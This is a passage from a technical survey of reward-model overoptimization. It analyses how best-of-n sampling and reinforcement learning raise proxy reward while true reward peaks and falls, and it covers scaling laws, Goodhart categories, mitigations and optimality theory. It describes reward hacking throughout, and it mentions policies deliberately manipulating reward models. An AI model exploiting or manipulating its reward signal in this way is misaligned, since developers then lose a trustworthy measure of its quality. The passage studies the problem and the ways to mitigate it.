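Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure the decline, using the gold model and the smaller proxies described earlier. The reference policy in most of their experiments was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers written by people. In each pair of training responses, the one with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy's average was zero, rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and computed the curves with the subset-average estimator.

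After trying different formulas on all their data, they settled on this one for the gold reward of best-of-n:

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each reward model. In terms of the divergence K in nats, R = α√K − βK. The first term is a gain that grows with the square root of the divergence, as expected from the ceiling, and the second is a loss proportional to the divergence.

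The slope of R is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) nats. The gold reward at the peak is α²/(4β). (The caption of one plot in the paper gives the maximum gold score as α/(2β), but that is the value of d at the peak.) Gold reward returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

The table works this out for α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, numbers chosen only for illustration.

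| n | Nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.75 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.75 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.70 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-12 gets three quarters of the peak gain, and best-of-147 gets 96% of it with a tenth of the samples. Past the peak, going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of the gain. Gold reward would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. A developer who uses best-of-n to serve answers is therefore unlikely to do much damage by overshooting a peak like this one. The fall matters more as a warning about reinforcement learning, which can optimize much further.

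The curve's flat top also makes the peak hard to locate precisely, because small errors in the measured rewards can move the estimated peak a long way along the horizontal axis.

The formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also fit the results of a later test at n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues call a true advance prediction. This is good evidence, because few studies of this kind commit to a formula before collecting the data that could refute it. But the test extends the range less than the jump in n suggests, since d increases only from 2.43 to 3.16, about 30%.

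The formula must also fail once d is large enough. Under it, gold reward falls without limit as d grows, but best-of-n with a very large n returns the response that the reward model scores highest, and that response has a finite gold reward.

They found no formula for the proxy reward that both fits and extrapolates well. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, but the curve bends slightly, so a straight line fits badly.

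### What moves the peak

With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, α and β both change roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β falls as the model grows. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If β in the example doubled to 0.24, the peak would move from 6.25 nats to 1.56, or from about 1,400 samples to about 12, and would be half as high. If β halved to 0.06, the peak would be twice as high but would lie at 25 nats, far beyond what best-of-n can reach.

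More training data also raises gold reward and reduces overoptimization, but α and β follow no clean pattern as the amount of data changes. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need much less data to get past this threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that some other internal findings contradict this.

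They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could predict the peak in gold reward from the held-out loss.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters using the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, as one would expect of a model that already answers well. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. If this holds generally, which two policy sizes are not enough to establish, the reward model determines how many nats of optimization can be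 applied before gold reward starts to fall, and the policy determines how much gold reward those nats add.

### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as two ways that optimizing a measure goes wrong, and they take the names for these from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

α reflects *regressional Goodhart*, which is selection for noise along with quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. A response with a very high proxy reward then probably has both a good gold reward and a lucky error. On average, the share of its lead that is real is

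variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

When the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the average gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. If both standard deviations are 1, best-of-64 raises the proxy reward by 3.31 on average and the gold reward by 1.66. A perfect reward model would raise the gold reward by 2.34.

The share stays the same however hard one selects, so noise of this kind makes the line less steep but never bends it downwards. Gao and colleagues prove that the same result holds approximately for small errors of any shape within fixed limits. They propose using the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α to measure how much noise selection picks up. This measure is only rough, because the proxy curve is not quite straight.

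β reflects *extremal Goodhart*, the failure of a reward model on responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward. In its favour, β shrinks smoothly as reward models grow, as one would expect if larger models cope better with unfamiliar responses. But they didn't measure the reward models' errors on such responses separately, so this is an interpretation of the fit and not a finding.

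It is also unclear why the loss should grow in proportion to the nats. One possible explanation is that flaws in the reward model are much rarer on some prompts than on others. Suppose that on every prompt the reward model greatly overrates some response. On a tenth of prompts that response turns up between once in 10 samples and once in 100, on another tenth between once in 100 and once in 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in n, which adds 2.3 nats, then exposes the flaw on about another tenth of prompts. If an exposed flaw lowers gold reward by 2.8 compared with the response that would otherwise have won, the average loss is about 0.12 per nat, which is the β of the example. On a single prompt, gold reward would instead drop suddenly, which fits the jagged curve for the riddle about something full of holes. Nobody has checked whether real flaws are spread this way.

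The taxonomy has two more categories. In *causal Goodhart*, the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but choosing longer answers doesn't make them more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like noise in their curves. In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They considered their models too weak to do this and warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

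### How much preference data the peak requires

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the achievable gain grows like

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the KL divergence from the reference policy.

The law comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The ceiling of σ√(2K) still applies, and the limited data impose a second one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. So a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and its gain is at most σ√(2·log(1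 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the complete ranking. Choosing the best relevant response from that ranking gives a gain of about σ√(2·log(p√(2M))) if K is large enough. For large M, the logarithm is half the one in the ceiling, so the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels, but the constants change.

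They conclude that developers should let K grow like log(pM), because a smaller K misses possible gains and a larger K risks overoptimization. This is hard to apply because nobody knows p for real prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling would be 8.7 nats if p were 1%, but only 4.1 nats if p were 0.01%.

The simplified model also contains no decline in gold reward. The proof uses an ideal proxy, the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data. A policy's average reward under this proxy equals its average gold reward, so optimizing too hard neither raises nor lowers gold reward. Measured curves fall because their reward models are worse than this ideal, so the law describes only the height of the peak.

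Aouad and colleagues tested it on the peaks of the best-of-n curves from their pools of 8,192 responses. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding prompts, but not of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

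For the smallest reward model, a straight-line function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Straight-line functions of √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, which is strong evidence against them. But a straight-line function of log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no difference between it and the √(log M) function. For the larger reward models trained on noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M) over log M, though again by small margins.

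The square-root law fitted less well with noisy labels. Sampling labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities changed about a third of them, and the law then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the noiseless experiments. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). Aouad and colleagues suggest that the predicted growth takes longer to appear when labels are noisy.

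The two candidates are hard to tell apart because log M only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6 in the experiment, and its square root is nearly a straight line over that range. Their predictions differ much more at larger M. Repeating the gain from increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons if gains grow like log M, and 1.2 billion if they grow like its square root. Either way, doubling the data will raise the peak only a little.

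The law fitted well even though the assumption of normal rewards didn't hold exactly either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### Recent curves on open models

Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge. Several newer experiments use problems with known answers instead, so the gold reward is whether the selected response is correct.

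Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per problem from the open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used an open reward model to select one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512, which corresponds to 5.2 nats of optimization. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with other reward models. They also tested two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the second of which includes problems outside mathematics.

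The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. The last two columns use a penalty for unfamiliar responses. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They treat a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual, and subtract the error from the score.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
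|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty makes the decline on GSM8K much smaller. Yu and colleagues say the resulting curve improves steadily with n, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model worked better than either method that used it, so the reward model's preferences were harmful there.

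Bad reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the collapse to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple choice, where guessing would do better than that. The prompts required a particular answer format, and in one GSM8K example the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format in its top 0.2%. Selection may have favoured responses that the automatic grader could not parse. This would still be a failure of the reward model, but a less worrying one than a preference for wrong answers.

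Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested more combinations, using three open policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion, and three sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with n up to 1,024. Accuracy typically rose at first, then fell at large n while the proxy reward kept rising. They saw the same pattern on general instructions from the public AlpacaFarm collection, with a reward model as the judge. Overoptimization under best-of-n is therefore not limited to GPT-3 or to one laboratory's reward models, although most of these policies are small by current standards.

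### Where gold reward did not fall

Some experiments found no decline, for several different reasons.

Sometimes the curve is too short to show a decline. WebGPT's predicted curve matched human preference up to n = 64, or about 3.2 nats. In the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, gold reward is still rising at that point and peaks at about n = 1,400, or about 6 nats, so a match up to n = 64 is little evidence about what happens at larger n.

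Better scoring can also keep gold reward from falling over the range of n tested. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using open models, with n up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways.

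Gold reward did not decline with either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, whether or not labels were flipped. It did decline with a plain average when the labels were noisy, since one reward model that badly overrates a response can pull the average up. For reward models with 44 million parameters, the three methods gave a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

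Coste and colleagues found that conservative scoring "practically eliminates overoptimization" in their experiments, which went up to 8.4 nats. But their five reward models were trained from the same pretrained model on the same labels, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and combining their scores cannot correct a mistake that all five make. If such a mistake involved a very rare response, it would show up only beyond 8.4 nats.

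Other methods avoid the decline because they stop moving away from the reference policy. Hsu and colleagues tested a rule that picks a response at random with probability proportional to its score. This rule converges to a fixed policy as n grows, so additional samples hardly change the output. Its gold reward levelled off early and didn't fall, but it missed gains that best-of-n achieved at moderate n. The flat curve doesn't show that the reward model can withstand more optimization, because the rule stops adding optimization as n grows.

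The choice of reward model can reverse the trend. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, selected among responses to harmful requests, using only responses that had passed a safety filter. With the same candidates, increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of selected responses that were unsafe from 9.1% to 13.4% under one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% under another.

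## How close best-of-n comes to the best trade of reward against KL

A best-of-n curve would understate what an optimizer can do to a reward model if another policy could get far more proxy reward at the same KL. The highest proxy reward any policy can reach at a given KL has a known formula, so we can calculate how far best-of-n falls short of it.

### The best possible policy

The optimum is *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward:

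π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the positive number β sets how strongly the policy favors high-scoring responses. A large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weighted by β would produce this policy if training worked perfectly, but trained policies usually fall well short of it.

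The proof uses the same identity as the σ√(2K) ceiling for normally distributed rewards. Setting f = r/β and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

average reward under π = β · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β) )

Among policies that are equally far from the reference policy, only the last term differs. It is zero for π_β and positive for every other policy, so π_β gets the highest average reward. The identity also implies that a policy with close to the optimal reward must be close to π_β in distribution, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference is no larger than π_β's, and its average reward is within 0.1 of π_β's, then its KL divergence from π_β is at most 0.1/β.

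In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, best-of-4 uses 0.53 nats and raises the average proxy reward from 1.60 to 2.28. Tilting with the same 0.53 nats raises it to 2.32, so best-of-4 gets 94% of the possible gain.

### The win rate of best-of-n

Tilting depends on the size of the rewards, while best-of-n uses only their order, so a fair comparison needs a measure that also depends only on order. The usual choice is the *win rate*, the probability that a response from the new policy has a higher proxy reward than one from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

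When samples never tie, best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference policy with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues explain this by imagining that we draw n+1 samples from the reference policy, pick one at random as the opponent, and give the other n to best-of-n. Best-of-n loses only if the opponent is the best of all n+1 samples, which has probability 1/(n+1). Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time and best-of-64 wins 98.5%.

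If scores can tie, n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Suppose k of the n+1 samples share the top score, with k at least 2. The opponent is one of them with probability k/(n+1), and the comparison is then a draw, which counts as half a win. The win rate is therefore 1 − k/(2(n+1)), which equals n/(n+1) for a two-way tie and is lower for larger ties.

Ties cause much less error in the n/(n+1) formula for win rate than in the log n formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)/2 times the chance that two samples are the same response. For very large n, the shortfall approaches half the probability of the top-scoring response. For the coin this is a quarter, so its win rate levels off at 75%.

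### The best win rate for a given number of nats

A policy's win rate is the average percentile rank of its responses, because a response at rank u beats a fraction u of the reference policy's samples. The policy with the highest win rate for its nats is therefore exponential tilting with the rank u in place of the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) work this out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, assuming continuous rewards. Ranks are uniform under the reference policy, so the tilted policy's ranks have density c·exp(cu)/(exp(c) − 1) for some positive c, and integration gives

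win rate = ( (c−1)·exp(c) + 1 ) / ( c·(exp(c) − 1) )

KL = ( (c−1)·exp(c) + 1 ) / ( exp(c) − 1 ) − log( (exp(c) − 1)/c )

The optimal policy reaches an 80% win rate with c at about 4.80 and a KL divergence of 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with 0.636 nats, 3% more. At 0.636 nats, the optimal policy wins 80.4% of the time. Gui and colleagues find that the gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point.

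The two policies are so close because their density ratios have almost the same shape near the top of the ranking. The logarithm of the optimal density ratio is linear in u with slope c. For best-of-n, the logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u, which is nearly linear close to u = 1, with slope n−1. The curves separate at low ranks, where neither policy returns many responses.

For continuous rewards, best-of-n and tilting on ranks give practically the same policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy with the same win rate is 0.02 nats for n = 4 and about 0.0001 nats for n = 64. Any other property of the responses, including their gold reward, must therefore be nearly the same under both.

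### Sampling until a response is good enough

Some sensible selection rules are less efficient than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues compare it with *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. This is the hard cutoff from earlier sections, so if a fraction w of the reference policy's responses qualify, the rule's KL divergence is log(1/w). Its win rate is 1 − w/2, and it needs 1/w draws on average.

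An 80% win rate requires w = 0.4, which gives a KL of 0.92 nats. The table compares the three policies at the win rates best-of-n reaches for several values of n.

| n | Win rate | Nats, best-of-n | Nats, best possible | Nats, threshold rule | Average draws, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.405 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.916 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 1.833 | 2.140 | 8.5 |
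| 64 | 98.5% | 3.175 | 3.174 | 3.481 | 32.5 |

For large n, the threshold rule uses 0.31 nats (1 − log 2) more KL than the optimum because it treats all qualifying responses alike, although the best of them add more to the win rate than those that barely qualify. But it needs only about half as many samples as best-of-n for the same win rate. Best-of-n is therefore the better choice when staying close to the reference policy matters more than saving computing power.

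The KL divergence of the threshold rule can be estimated from the number of draws it takes, without knowing w or the probability of any response. If the rule accepts draw number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) nats, or zero if it accepts the first draw. For example, the estimate for a run that accepts its fifth draw is 2.08 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average.

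### When the size of the reward matters

Best-of-n is less efficient when measured by average proxy reward instead of win rate. The size of the loss depends on the reward distribution. For normally distributed rewards, tilting reaches the σ√(2K) ceiling. Best-of-2 gets 91% of the gain that tilting gets at the same KL, best-of-64 gets 93% and best-of-1,000 gets 94%. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, best-of-64 gets only 75%.

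Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that, ignoring ties, best-of-n is optimal for the average reward if and only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u, where u is the percentile rank. Such rewards have a maximum, with many responses just below it and a long tail of bad ones. Best-of-n is optimal for them because tilting multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, and the exponential of a multiple of log u is a power of u, like the best-of-n density ratio. Every n is then optimal for some β. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined had longer tails of bad responses, which made them closer to this shape.

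Best-of-n falls furthest short of the best trade when a rare response scores far above everything else. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses that have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has a KL of 1.23 nats and an average reward of 0.42, while tilting with the same KL gets 0.53. The middle response is hardly better than the worst one, but best-of-10 returns it 54% of the time because it ranks second. Tilting returns it only 13% of the time and puts more of the probability on the top response.

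Soft best-of-n can get closer to the tilted policy in such cases. Its multiplier is written here as 1/β, so that β means the same as in the tilted policy. As n grows with β fixed, its distribution approaches the tilted one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh(1/(2β))² / n

With β = 0.25 and n = 64, the bound is 0.21 nats. With β = 0.1 it is 86 nats, which is useless, so the guarantee covers only mild tilting. The paper also sketches a proof that the divergence cannot shrink faster than 1/n, but this claim seems to be wrong. In the paper's two-response example, with equal probabilities and β = 1, the divergence shrinks roughly a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in n. At n = 64 it is about 0.00002 nats, while the bound is 0.004. Soft best-of-n is therefore closer to the optimum than the theorem guarantees.

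### Long responses

Yang and colleagues studied what happens as responses get longer, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If the number of samples grows exponentially with length, so that n = exp(mδ) for m tokens, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and rewards also depend only on nearby tokens.

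These theorems describe a situation that is out of reach in practice. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 150 samples, but a 1,000-token response needs about 5 × 10²¹. They also concern only the gap per token, so the gap for a whole response could still grow, though more slowly than the response's length.

Yang and colleagues ran numerical tests closer to practice, comparing best-of-n with the tilted policy on random reference policies and rewards for n up to 1,000. The KL divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats when there were more than 1,000 possible responses, and it stayed below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. Random rewards rarely include a single response far above the rest, so these tests leave out the hardest cases for best-of-n.

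### Is best-of-n optimal when the reward model is wrong?

So far the comparison has used proxy reward. Two theoretical papers, both with Adam Block as an author, analyze how well best-of-n does on the true reward when the reward model has errors, and they reach apparently opposite conclusions.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure performance by the average true reward, and compare best-of-n with a better policy that one would like to match. They describe the reward model's accuracy by its root-mean-square error ε on samples from the reference policy. The difficulty of matching the better policy depends on C, the average density ratio of its responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short by at most

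C/n + ε·√n

The C/n term covers responses that best-of-n cannot return as often as the better policy does. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability at most n-fold, and since the better policy's density ratio averages C, at most a fraction C/n of its responses can have a ratio above n. The same limit means the mean squared error can grow at most n-fold and its square root at most √n-fold, which gives the ε·√n term.

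An example shows that the √n growth can happen. Suppose the reward model is accurate except on one response in 64, which it overrates by 0.4 and so places just above all the others. Best-of-64 returns an overrated response 63% of the time. If the other responses are about equally good and truly 0.4 better than the overrated ones, the average loss is 0.25, although the reward model's error on ordinary samples, ε, is only 0.05.

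With the best choice of n, best-of-n still has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and in some constructed cases it can do no better. Huang and colleagues, who construct these cases, also prove that their method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, achieves a shortfall of about √C·ε, the smallest any method can guarantee. With ε = 0.001, C = 4 and all constants set to 1, the best n is 400 and the bound for best-of-n is 0.03, compared with 0.002 for *InferenceTimePessimism*.

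InferenceTimePessimism makes the density ratio grow in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cutoff, so an extreme score has much less influence than under exponential tilting. A separate parameter sets the strength of selection, so drawing more samples only makes the result more precise. In experiments on GSM8K, best-of-n again lost accuracy at large n, while InferenceTimePessimism stayed close to its highest accuracy.

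Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that best-of-n is optimal if one judges performance by win rate on the true ordering. They measure the reward model's error by p, the fraction of pairs of reference samples it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring logarithms, they bound the shortfall in win rate against a better policy by n·p plus a term for the part of that policy whose density ratio to the reference exceeds n. They prove that no method can do better than the best balance between these terms, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

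### Why both results can be true

As Sriraman and Block acknowledge, the theorems are consistent because they concern different goals. Suppose 999 in 1,000 responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and the other has a reward of 1. A policy that always gives the best ordinary response has a win rate of 99.9% and an average reward of 0.1. Always giving the exceptional response raises the win rate only to 99.95% but raises the average reward tenfold. The hard cases for best-of-n in the average-reward theory involve rare responses like this one, and missing them hardly affects the win rate.

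If every response is either right or wrong, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Huang and colleagues find that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in this case too. The results disagree only for graded rewards, where each method can do poorly by the other's standard. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism's shortfall in win rate exceeds that of a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

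Win rate is the natural measure for a chat model that people judge by comparing answers, and it matches the way developers train reward models. It is a poor measure of safety because a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly worse one, so a policy can win 99% of its comparisons and still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Both theories give worst-case results with unspecified constants, so neither predicts how much best-of-n loses in practice. Human judges disagree roughly a quarter of the time, and if a reward model misordered a quarter of all pairs, the bound n·p would reach 1 at n = 4 and guarantee nothing. The losses Gao and colleagues measured grow in proportion to the nats, and so to log n, which is far slower than √n or n. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism or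 needed fewer samples.

Both sides agree that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is too large. Sriraman and Block's penalized variant avoids this and is in effect a quantilizer. For a fixed M, it returns one of the best N/M of N samples at random, and the part of the bound that comes from reward-model errors stays at M·p as N grows. The policy has the same form as the threshold rule, which used more nats than necessary. With M = 64, it uses almost a nat more than best-of-64 but raises the win rate, measured by the proxy reward, only from 98.5% to 99.2%. Taylor showed that it is the best policy for a given cap on the density ratio, but best-of-n is nearly the best for a given number of nats.

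### Proxy reward per nat and gold reward per nat

Calling best-of-n efficient can mean that it gets a lot of proxy reward per nat or a lot of gold reward per nat. The theory of exponential tilting covers only the proxy reward. The three-answer example shows how much the two can differ. Every policy in this table is 0.53 nats from the reference policy, which has an average proxy reward of 1.60 and an average gold reward of 1.40.

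| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Tilting on the proxy reward | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 2.32 | 1.42 |
| Tilting on the gold reward | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.93 | 1.89 |

Tilting on the proxy reward gains the most proxy reward for a given KL, but it gains almost no gold reward because it moves more probability to the padded long answers. Best-of-4 gains more gold reward here only because it happens to favour the medium answer. If the long answer had been the best one, tilting on the proxy reward would have gained more of both rewards.

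Tilting on the gold reward gains 0.49 at a KL of 0.53 nats, the most any policy could gain at that KL. Best-of-4 gets 0.19 of that. If the reward model ranked the medium answer first, best-of-4 would return that answer 87% of the time and gain 0.47, with the same n and selection method.

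## Why reinforcement learning spends more KL than best-of-n

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward, so KL values from a best-of-n curve do not apply directly to a training run.

### Measuring the KL of a trained policy

For best-of-n, the choice of n fixes the KL, or at least a ceiling on it, before anyone draws a sample. No such formula exists for a trained model. The definition sums over every possible response, so an exact calculation is "intractable in most cases", as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) puts it. Developers estimate the KL instead. They draw N responses from the trained policy, compute how probable each one is under both models, and average the log-ratio:

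KL ≈ (1/N) · Σ [ log π(yᵢ) − log π_ref(yᵢ) ]

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) takes this average over the group of responses to each prompt. The responses must come from the trained policy, because averaging the same log-ratio over the reference policy's responses would estimate the negative of the divergence with the two policies swapped.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the chain rule for KL also applies token by token, so small changes accumulate over a response. If training raises the probability of the reference policy's most likely next token from 0.6 to 0.75, that adds 0.05 nats, a change few readers would notice. The same change at each of 200 tokens would add up to 10 nats, as much as best-of-60,000.

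The estimate is noisy, and with few samples it can be negative, although the true KL never is. To avoid this, Coste and colleagues use half the average of the squared log-ratio in their reinforcement learning runs. This is close to the KL when the two policies are similar, but not when they are far apart. If the log-ratios are those of whole responses, as the formula suggests, best-of-12,500 would score 36 on this scale, although its KL is 8.4 nats. Their reinforcement learning plots stop at 150, which would mean a KL of at most 17 nats. Coste and colleagues warn that the two scales differ. A reader who missed the warning could compare 150 with 8.4 and conclude that training had gone 18 times as far as best-of-n, when the true figure may be about two.

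Work on reasoning models uses another convention, the average KL per token. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports 0.041 for one trained model, which adds up to about 410 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens.

### The law for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods using the same gold model and the same kinds of proxy. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update can move the policy, and in most runs they applied no KL penalty. The gold reward followed

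R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL. For best-of-n the bracket contains d in place of log d, so the reinforcement learning curve bends much more gently. One value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

The slope of the curve is α − β − β·log d, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. The reward falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. The table compares this law, with α = 0.36 and β = 0.12, to the earlier best-of-n example. The numbers are illustrative because the paper plots its curves without listing the coefficients.

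| Nats | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 6.25 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.00 (200 billion samples) | 0.83 |
| 55 | out of reach | 0.89 (peak) |
| 150 | out of reach | 0.73 |

The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β. In this example, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 nats to 181. Extrapolating to the peak from a fit to the early part of a training run is therefore likely to give a large error.

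The law's slope is infinite at the origin. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, no policy can gain more than √2·d, so the law overstates the gain when d is small enough. In the example this happens only below d = 0.00015, which is far too small to matter. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this form extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, which needs a third parameter. The best-fitting powers were small, and a small power of d behaves almost like a logarithm, so they kept the simpler form.

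### How KL grows during training

Each PPO update starts from the policy left by the previous one, and the unpenalized objective does not include the reference policy. Two runs can therefore reach the same reward at different KL distances from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled the KL. In best-of-n, doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL.

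KL's quadratic growth suggests that successive updates push in much the same direction. KL behaves like a squared distance, so t equal steps along a straight line give a KL proportional to t². If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, as with random noise, KL would grow only in proportion to t.

Gao and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during training. They assume that distances d add up across rounds and that each new reward model has the same α and β. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, the law becomes

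R(d) = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. They expect this to break down when the rounds become too short, but did not test it.

### What a KL penalty changes

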